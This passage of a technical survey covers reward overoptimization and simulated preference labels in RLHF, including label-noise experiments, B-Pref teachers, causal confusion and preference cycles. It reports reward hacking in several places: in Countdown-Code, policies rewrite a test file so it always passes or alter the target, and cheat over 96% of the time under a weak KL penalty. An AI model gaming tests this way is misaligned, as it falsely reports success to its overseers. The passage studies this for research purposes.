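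The PPO formula also gives an estimate of the gain from retraining the reward model on new labels during training. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each and the same constants throughout. The final gold reward is then $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single reward model, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

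### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score and never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The falling accuracy of fixed reward models in the D2PO experiments is consistent with this explanation.

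Some proxy errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward hacking, points out that a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The review also cites an analysis of methods that select among finished answers, in which the true reward can improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover.

Errors in ranking the best answers are the most harmful. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) models the true reward of the starting policy's answers as spread evenly between 0 and 1, then distorts the proxy in different ways. One distortion reverses the order of the best answers. If it reverses the top half, every answer in that half still outscores every answer in the bottom half, so mild optimization helps, and a policy that chose evenly from the top half would average 0.75. But the highest proxy score goes to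 an answer just above the median, so strong optimization brings the policy's average back to its starting value of 0.5. Conversely, a proxy that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergence.

### Later measurements of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

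$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Their model treats the gold reward of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of its starting point can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about any others, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of those. That gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$. Raising $M$ from 2,000 to 300,000 lifts this second limit by only 27%.

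Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, with both fixed and random labels. The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the data. But the rule describes a ceiling that levels off, so it doesn't predict how far a policy's performance will fall if it exceeds the budget. It may also not apply when the judge is a written rule, because in a task like Word Collector a learner could in principle work out the word list and then score any unseen answer exactly.

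Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use an ordinary reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists DPO among the affected methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, as the proxy. On a benchmark unlike its training data, a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. Its gold score then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

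A proxy that agrees more often with the gold judge can still be worse to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes, which it did for 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller judges, some that answered directly and some that wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when the smaller judges labeled pairs of stories for online DPO, training with the direct-answer judges led to the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

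When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained on the reasoning judge's labels peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual scale of Elo, the chess rating system, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the later one about 85% of the time. The policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which had no training on gold labels, was at 542 by the same step. The direct-answer judge's policy peaked at 961.

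The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, using supervised fine-tuning for the direct-answer judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges. The gold judge also answers directly and had supervised training, so the direct-answer judges may share more of its errors on unfamiliar text. A limited follow-up with a different trained judge was inconclusive.

### What a trained judge adds and what it costs

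No short description captures a trained judge's preferences, so a reward model has to generalize from incomplete evidence, as it would with human labels. The reward model's mistakes therefore arise in training, and the experimenter doesn't have to invent them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard for both the smaller judges and the policies trained on them, so both stages have the same target preferences.

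When a trained model is the judge, its own errors are treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues print sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the correct answer, "A sponge", had the highest proxy score, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top proxy score went to a sentence about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. The experiment is designed to catch this kind of proxy error. But among 30,000 samples, the top proxy score went to a sentence about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, so the experiment counts it as a better answer than the sponge.

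An experiment judged by a gold model can't detect errors that the proxy shares with it. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to people. Their gold and proxy models are all versions of GPT-3, which makes shared errors more likely and could lead the experiment to understate overoptimization.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used PairRM, a public reward model, as the gold judge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, and had GPT-4 evaluate the results as a partial check. The paper calls a policy hacked if PairRM rates it as improved and GPT-4 rates it as worse. Even in that case, it counts PairRM's judgments as accurate within the experiment, while acknowledging that they would diverge from human preferences. This is consistent if the aim is to compare ways of learning from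 a given judge. Labeling the pairs whose two responses had the closest implicit rewards under the policy worked better than labeling random pairs. In the D2PO experiments, choosing pairs in a similar way, but by the reward model's scores, had made little difference.

### Judges larger than the policy

A gold judge no more complex than the learner's reward model might be unrealistically easy to copy. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, therefore built their simulated annotator on Gemini Pro and the learner's reward models on the much smaller Gemini Nano, to reflect that people may behave in more complex ways than the learner can model. They didn't fine-tune the model that generated the answers, also Gemini Nano, and improved its output only by using the reward model to select among many samples.

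Asghari and colleagues also used a judge much larger than their policy. The judge scores both answers, and a random draw with the Bradley–Terry probability determines which one is labeled as preferred. The learner's reward model is smaller than the judge but assumes the same formula, so it has the correct form for the noise. It might not with human labels, because human inconsistency need not follow that formula.

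For evaluation, they used the same judge but skipped the random draw. The reported win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the judge prefers the trained policy's answer to the original model's. This removes noise from the measurement. It also means a 70% win rate could reflect a mild preference on every prompt or a near-certain one on most of them.

The researchers also used the judge to choose the final policy for the offline baseline. They saved a copy of the policy every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. If the gold reward fell late in training, the reported results would not show it, because this selection would discard the affected copies. A developer relying on human labels would have to pay for the extra comparisons used for this selection.

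The judge that supplies training labels can also be larger than the policy. Raychev and colleagues found that, for a 4-billion-parameter policy, direct-answer judges above 4 billion parameters continued to improve the gold rating, though the pattern was less regular for reasoning judges. They caution that this does not establish that judging is harder than writing.

### An exact reward hidden from training

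A larger judge may be more realistic, but its scores are no easier to check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) returns to an exact gold reward and puts the flaw in the proxy instead. The task comes from the Countdown arithmetic game, in which a player must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 5 and 7 and the target is 37, 5 × 7 + 2 is a solution.

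The policy receives two Python files and can change both. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns `True` without an error, and 0 otherwise. The gold reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A policy could earn the proxy reward without the gold reward by changing the target to 14 and entering 2 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always returns `True`.

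Training uses the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, while the gold reward is used only for evaluation. The rate of reward hacking is the share of answers with a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 0. Khalifa and colleagues chose the task because the proxy and gold rewards can differ, yet a program can still compute the gold reward easily and exactly. These two properties rarely occur together. In ordinary math training, checking the final answer leaves almost no loophole, while in realistic coding work, judging the true quality of a solution takes a lot of effort.

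The measure depends only on the result, so if a policy disables the test but also enters a correct expression, both rewards are 1 and the answer doesn't count as hacking.

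## Experiments that add errors to known preferences

In Countdown-Code, the policy exploits a flaw in the program that gives the reward. A more ordinary flaw in human feedback is that some of the labels are wrong. An experimenter who knows the true preference can reproduce this flaw by corrupting a chosen share of the labels, then train a policy on them and score it by the uncorrupted reward.

Existing preference datasets don't allow as clean a test, because they already contain an unknown number of errors. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a more noise-resistant relative of DPO, altered 20% of the labels in two such datasets. DPO's win rate fell by 14.4% and IPO's by 5.0%. But the proposed method already beat DPO by 16% on summaries with the original labels. *ROPO* takes this as evidence that those labels were noisy, though the method may be better for some unrelated reason. If a quarter of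 the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would fix some errors and add others, leaving 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 35%, wrong. The experiment would then compare error rates of 25% and 35%, instead of 0% and 20%. With a known reward, the error rate starts at zero and the experimenter decides which labels to corrupt.

### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around simulated robots, so a simulated teacher compares two short clips of movement instead of two texts. A clip has $H$ time steps, each with a true reward $r_t$, and the teacher adds these up with weights:

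$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

If $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally, and if $\gamma$ is smaller, later steps count more. The rest of the program amounts to one formula for the chance that the teacher marks clip 1 as preferred:

$$P = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(\beta(G_1 - G_2)\big) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of then recording the wrong one. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) Two thresholds come before the draw, one for refusing to answer and one for declaring a tie. The six teachers differ in these settings:

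- Oracle has an infinite $\beta$ and no flaws, so it always prefers the clip with the higher total.
- Stoc has $\beta = 1$, which makes its labels Bradley–Terry draws. It mislabels 27% of pairs whose totals differ by 1.
- Mistake flips 10% of Oracle's labels, however large the difference. (The paper's appendix prints a flip rate of 0, presumably a misprint, since that would make Mistake identical to Oracle.)
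- Skip gives no label when both clips fall below a minimum total.
- Equal returns a tie when the two totals are close.
- Myopic has $\gamma = 0.9$. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps then carry more than half of the weight.

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are 10% of the current policy's average total reward in a clip of the same length, so Skip becomes stricter as the policy improves.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that train on a learned reward model: PrefPPO, which uses PPO, and PEBBLE, which rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle. Their paper shows these comparisons as charts, but *RIME* (2024), which proposes a way to filter out suspect labels, gives numbers for PEBBLE. The first two rows of the table are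 true returns and the last two are success rates.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | 30% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 125 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 22% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 9% |

Random mistakes did by far the most damage. They halved the return on Walker and cut performance on Quadruped and Button Press by about four fifths, even though *RIME* gives runs with 30% mistakes at least twice as many labels as runs with few mistakes. The other differences are less certain, because results on Quadruped and Hammer vary widely between runs. If Equal's advantage is real, a likely reason is that Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, while a tie trains the reward model to treat the difference as small.

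Even the filtering method performs worse as mistakes increase. With a fixed number of labels, its return on Walker was 909 when 10% of the labels were wrong, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels raised the return at 30% to 741.

### What random flips do to a margin

Suppose the first of two answers wins a comparison with true probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $e$. The recorded label favors the first answer either because it won and the label survived, or because it lost and the label flipped:

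$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

Uniform flips therefore shrink every margin by the same factor, $1-2e$. If $e$ is below one half, the answer that should win a pair still wins it more than half the time.

The smaller margin makes the better answer harder to identify. For a close pair, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. Compared with having no flipped labels, this means 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. This explains why raising the flip rate from 20% to 30% hurt much more than raising it from 10% to 20%, and why extra labels helped.

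A Bradley–Terry reward model reads a win rate as a difference in reward, and on that scale flips compress large differences more than small ones:

| True reward gap | Apparent gap, 10% flips | Apparent gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 0.85 |

Flipping 10% of the labels makes a reward gap of 2 look like 1.42. Two successive gaps of 2 would then add to 2.84, but the combined gap of 4 looks like 2.05. The corrupted labels therefore don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even if the original labels did.

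### Flipped labels in language model training

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) adapted this approach to text. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined the true preference on two tasks, summarizing posts and answering in a dialogue. A 770-million-parameter policy generated the answers and was trained on the corrupted labels with DPO. The study measured how often the reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting policy's.

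The experiments added errors in three ways, at rates from 5% to 50%. The first method flipped labels at random. The second drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in reward divided by an adjustable temperature, so higher temperatures made labels noisier. The third added normally distributed noise to the gold scores before comparing them. The second and third methods make errors more likely on pairs with similar scores.

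Each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points up to an error rate of 30%, but by 20 to 30 points above 40%. This acceleration is roughly what would be expected from the arithmetic for random flips. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained policy beat the starting policy more than half of the time, and only completely random labels made it worse than the starting policy.

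At equal error rates, the three kinds of error did similar harm, as measured by win rate. Errors on close pairs might still reduce reward less, since the two answers are nearly equal in reward. Win rate could easily hide this difference because narrow and large losses count the same.

A temperature of 1 leaves the gold scores unchanged, so the labels are ordinary Bradley–Terry draws. In their experiments, these draws have an error rate of a little over 20% on summaries and a little under 30% on dialogue.

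Discarding close pairs helped when the errors were mostly on close pairs. The best results came from keeping only pairs in which the Bradley–Terry probability of the better answer was above about 0.8 (a reward gap of at least 1.4), although this discarded more than half of the data. The filter didn't help with random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. It also used the gold scores, so a developer without access to them would probably benefit less. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help, and neither did more dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting.

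Another remedy changes the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for labels with a known flip rate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

The second loss treats the recorded loser as the winner. To see why the formula works, write $A$ for the DPO loss under the correct label and $B$ for the loss under the wrong one. Averaged over flips, the numerator is

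$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)A - eB\big] + e\big[(1-e)B - eA\big] = (1-2e)A$$

The terms in $B$ cancel, and dividing by $1-2e$ leaves the loss that correct labels would have given, but the correction doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed. At a flip rate of 10% the two losses have weights of 1.125 and −0.125, but at 40% the weights are 3 and −2, so a few unlucky flips can change the policy a lot. The correction also requires the flip rate, which in practice only the person who flipped the labels knows.

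Experiments support this limitation. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels in a public safety dataset, and every method got worse. Plain DPO was highly sensitive. The corrected loss and a variant that softens every label slowed the decline, but both still got noticeably worse at the higher rates. Earlier, Lee and colleagues had found little gain from softened labels in robotics.

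*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead weights each pair by how strongly the current policy favors one answer over the other. Policies trained this way with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with a DPO policy trained on unflipped labels. Because the researchers knew which labels they had flipped, they could check which pairs the method corrected most. Its correction concentrated on the flipped pairs, while a competing method, PLC-DPO, spread its correction evenly across all pairs.

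Part of the advantage in these win rates must come from something other than repairing the flips, because a method that undid every flip and changed nothing else would match DPO on unflipped labels and win about 50%. This other source might also explain why the advantage doesn't shrink as the flip rate rises.

### Errors tied to a feature

Human errors are unlikely to fall evenly. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant flip rate with a function $N$ of the pair:

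$$p' = p\,(1-N) + (1-p)\,N$$

If $N$ is above one half for some pair, the wrong answer is labeled as preferred more often than the right one, and collecting more labels for that pair only makes the mistake look more certain.

Labeling errors can reverse a preference even at a rate below one half if the rate depends on which answer should win. Suppose annotators reverse 40% of the comparisons that the shorter answer should win and get all the others right. If the shorter answer should win half of all comparisons, they mislabel 20% of the data. A short answer with a reward advantage of 1 has a true win rate of 73%. Random flips at 20% would lower this to 64%, but the biased errors lower it to 0.73 × 0.6, or 44%, so the labels favor the longer, worse answer. The same reversal happens whenever the shorter answer is better by less than about 1.6. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly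 would rank all such pairs incorrectly.

This example is extreme, but annotators do lean toward longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports the tendency across several data-collection efforts and cites an estimate that a language model instructed to prefer length reproduces about 57% of the human labels in two public datasets. This tendency may not be an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, and detailed answers are naturally longer. Researchers can't tell from human labels alone whether annotators like the detail or are biased toward length. In a simulation, they can identify errors because the gold reward defines which answer is better.

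Li and colleagues trained simulated robots on labels with several kinds of structured error, using the filtering method from *RIME*. The table gives the true return for a running cheetah, averaged over five runs.

| Where the errors fall | 10% errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| On similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| On pairs the reward model is least sure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
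| On pairs that are similar and uncertain | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Errors on similar clips did moderate harm at most, which Li and colleagues suggest is because similar clips usually have similar true rewards. Errors on uncertain pairs did the most damage. They remove information where it would help the reward model most, and they are hard to filter out because the filter detects labels that contradict the model's predictions, and the model makes no firm prediction on these pairs. In 94% of the cheetah experiments, the filter wasn't the best method, even though the alternatives had no means of handling errors.

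How the type of error affects return depends on the task. On Walker, at a 30% error rate, random errors led to a lower return than errors on uncertain pairs (363 versus 498), and the spread between runs was over 100 points in both cases.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) flipped preference labels in language-model training with a probability that depended on the pair. DPO and SimPO, a related method, lost accuracy fastest as flips became more common. The paper's own method learns to predict which labels have flipped. The researchers had set the true flip probabilities, so they could compare the method's predictions with them.

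### Correct labels and a wrong reward

Removing every label error doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They mixed different shares of random actions into a skilled policy to produce 324 recordings, and labeled all 52,326 pairs by the true reward. They then trained a reward model on these labels and a policy on the reward model, and trained another policy on the true reward for comparison.

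| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the reward model had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. In almost all recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree. The policy lowered the signed difference further by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it.

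Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model rewards something that merely accompanies good behavior. Without a true reward, they would have seen only an accurate reward model and a policy that scored well on it. The true reward showed that the policy was bad and that the error was in the learned reward. The policy trained on the true reward succeeded, so the tasks were learnable. The reward model gave the failed feeding policy a score of 277 and the successful one 124, so reinforcement learning had found a policy that scored well on the learned reward.

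The same check gave the opposite result on another task, a running cheetah. With the largest dataset, the reward model scored the good policy far above the policy trained on that reward model (816 against 191), so the failure came from the reinforcement learning.

Causal confusion was worse when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model too little or too much information. When they hid whether food had reached the patient's mouth, success at feeding fell to 4%. In the reaching task, removing inputs that the true reward ignores, such as joint velocities, greatly improved the policy. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the reward model had misused an input that the true reward depends on.

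Drawing labels from a Bradley–Terry model mislabeled fewer than 3% of the pairs, but it made the policies much worse still, even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed as high as before. In the feeding task, the researchers also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards. On the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from correct labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the behavior that reinforcement learning produced, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

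This seems to conflict with the mild losses that Gao, Alon and Metzler found at much higher error rates, possibly because their policies trained on a fixed set of their own starting answers, while the robots could explore behavior that the reward model had never seen. Penalizing such exploration doesn't always help, since one such penalty made Tien and colleagues' results worse.

The nearest counterpart in language models is a reward model's bias toward longer responses, which *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also treats as a misleading correlation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also measured overoptimization without label errors, since every label agreed with their gold model.

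### How far invented errors resemble real ones

The error rates in these experiments are realistic. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite estimates that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences in one benchmark are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a lower range, 5% to 20%, as typical.

The pattern of the errors is a weaker point of these experiments. Flipping labels at random, as AlpacaFarm also does, is realistic only if people misjudge obvious pairs as often as difficult ones. Some of B-Pref's simulated teachers suit robots better than text. Gao, Alon and Metzler left out Myopic because readers don't usually judge a text by its ending, and Skip and Equal partly because text annotation often doesn't allow ties. They tested each kind of error separately, though real annotators presumably make several kinds.

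Other researchers have tried to make the simulated errors more humanlike. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different domain, and found that sending each question to the most reliable teacher worked much better than choosing one at random. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) points to biases that unfold over time, such as the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A teacher that adds up a reward for each step, as all of B-Pref's do, can't reproduce this tendency.

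Errors made by an actual judge can be much less harmful than the same share of random errors. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images of a pole that a policy had to keep upright. The model got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, yet the policy trained on its answers had a return of −201, against −2,237 with the same share of random errors. Most of the model's errors were on images that looked alike. On a harder task with a robot arm and a soccer ball, the three models they tried got 30% to 46% of comparisons wrong, again often on similar images, and none of the policies learned the task.

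*RIME* reports a similar result from a small test with people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. The filtering method still learned consecutive backflips. By the arithmetic for close pairs, if the errors had been random, the 100 labels would have been about as useful as four correct ones, which hardly seems enough. The students probably made most of their mistakes where they mattered little, or disagreed with the experts about what makes a good backflip.

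## What a written rule leaves out of human judgement

Singhal and colleagues print sample answers for each of their tasks. The best-scoring sample for Unique Nouns, with a score of 40, is a response to a request for a visually appealing time-tracking app with timers, reports and invoices. It contains no code, design or sentences, only a string of words that begins "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police Team Tools" and runs on through "Fireworks" and "Auto oven" until it hits the length limit.

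In the other samples for this task, the text gets worse as the score rises. Two answers about women in Mexico's economy score 11 and 12, and both use more or less grammatical sentences that mention Mexico. Two answers about visual symbolism score 19 and 21 and look like institution names run together. Six samples can't establish a trend, but there is an obvious reason to expect one, since every verb or preposition takes up space that a noun could fill.

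Word Collector answers are closer to ordinary prose. One answer that scores 18 responds to a request to record a sales conversation by promising "the best possible experience to generate the best possible data", but it gives no help. It still sounds like a helpful assistant, probably because the listed words come from assistants' answers.

Neither count depends on the prompt or on word order, so listing the 30 words alphabetically would earn the maximum reward in Word Collector for any request. The KL penalty is weak compared with these rewards. If the raw noun count is the reward and $\beta = 0.05$, the closed-form optimum multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for each extra noun. D2PO's fixed labels don't prevent such answers either, because the minimum of the DPO loss then doesn't depend on the reference model.

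Defenders reply that the tasks test a learning method, and that nobody was going to use the answers. As a test of steering, the noun string is a success, because the policy learned from comparisons what the judge rewards and moved far from its original prose to produce it. This reply is sound for questions about the method, such as whether one procedure earns more gold reward than another from the same labels, but it doesn't support a prediction that the better procedure will write better chat answers. Singhal and colleagues found no strong, consistent relation between their results and AlpacaEval scores, even in their chat experiments, where GPT-4 or a public reward model defined the gold reward.

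Prompt-independence is harder to dismiss because it changes the learning problem. In Word Collector, the same 30 words count whatever the prompt, so a label comparing two memos is also evidence about web applications, and all 5,600 gold labels help the learner with every prompt. People's reasons for preferring one memo over another apply much less well to web applications, so label counts from these tasks probably understate how many labels human feedback would require. The ranking of methods is more likely to carry over, since D2PO also did best on one of the two tasks where the score does depend on the prompt.

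### Natural text under a checkable reward

Outputs can become unnatural even with a larger model and a more sensible task. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs, with a reward that depended only on whether the fixed program passed its tests. Human fixes tend to change very little, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in its prompt not to.

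Their remedy is a second model, called a discriminator, that learns to distinguish human-written outputs from the policy's. The reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ passes the check}\,] \cdot D(x,y)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. A working fix earns 0.9 if the discriminator gives it a 90% chance of being human and 0.1 if it gives it 10%. A fix that fails its tests earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so any habit the policy overuses soon identifies its outputs and lowers their reward. With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the edits stayed close to human ones in size.

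Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. Correctness was harder to learn from examples than style.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on short stories, rewarding the policy when a language model chose its story over a human one. A policy trained on this reward alone gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator made the stories more varied and still raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. When given full stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length and training became unstable, so the researchers gave it summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

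Damani and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty could replace the discriminator. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task with an editable test file, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty they tried, compared with 1% with the discriminator. They explain that the penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of an honest answer's tokens. But their largest coefficient was only 0.01. For a reward between 0 and 1, the closed-form optimum at that setting favors a rewarded answer by a factor of up to $e^{100}$. A much larger penalty might have prevented the cheating, though it would probably also have slowed learning.

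In rule-scored tasks, gold reward doesn't measure qualities of the text that the rule leaves out. Two methods with equal gold reward could differ greatly in fluency, and their ranking might change if fluency counted. One could multiply the noun count by a discriminator's score, which would give bare lists of nouns almost no reward. However, the discriminator changes throughout training, so the product couldn't serve as a fixed gold reward. Researchers would have to keep the written rule for evaluation and measure fluency separately.

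### Disagreement and cycles

Preferences based on word count all fit a single ranking, while human labels often conflict, as the agreement rates of 63% to 77% mentioned earlier show. Agreement can be higher. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.67 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, among 100 annotators comparing online answers. On that scale, raw agreement of 65% between two equally likely choices is 0.30. The amount of disagreement evidently depends on the material, so simulations have no standard rate to copy.

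Some disagreement is a matter of taste, and more careful labelling won't remove it. It can even leave a group without any overall ranking. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. To match these majority preferences, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

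If each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these annotators' labels gives all three answers the same reward. It therefore predicts that the two answers in any pair are equally likely to be preferred, even though each annotator has a definite ranking and every pair has a two-to-one majority.

It is unclear how often this happens with human labels, because the most direct recent evidence concerns language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in models' own choices may come from mixing several coherent rankings, as in the table. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) instead infers that most cycles are noise, because removing them from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. That inference is weak, because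 a method that assumes a single ranking should benefit from losing the data that contradict it, whether those data are noise or real differences of opinion.

Researchers can build preference cycles into a constructed task and still know every label. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) did so with UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by changing which quality decides each pair. For example, answer A may beat B on honesty, B may beat C on helpfulness, and C may beat A on honesty.

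*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) added a fourth answer that beats the three in the cycle. The preference models in this experiment can represent cycles, and they learned in two stages, with accuracy rising from about 50% to 75% and then to 100%. Accuracy paused at 75% because a model that has found only the best answer gets three of the six pairs right and guesses the other three, for an average of 4.5 correct. An ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score, could get at most five pairs right, or 83%, because any ranking must contradict at least one pair in the cycle.

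A reward model's high accuracy on word counts doesn't indicate how accurate it could be on labels from people who disagree with each other. Comparisons between DPO and a separate reward model are less affected by this problem, since both rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption and neither can represent a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Failures on constructed tasks are also more likely than successes to carry over to human preferences. In the D2PO experiments, the fixed reward models fell to chance accuracy on some tasks even though their judge never contradicted itself, so inconsistent labels can't have been the cause.

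The defenders can add that a single consistent judge is a fair model of some real situations, such as when one developer writes the guidelines and settles every dispute. The proof about cycles also assumes that each individual's preferences are consistent.

### Total reward and regret

A written rule also determines which features of an answer or behavior count. Word Collector adds up points for what an answer contains, and B-Pref's simulated teachers add up the rewards within a clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested whether people judge behavior this way by comparing two models of how a person chooses between short segments of behavior.

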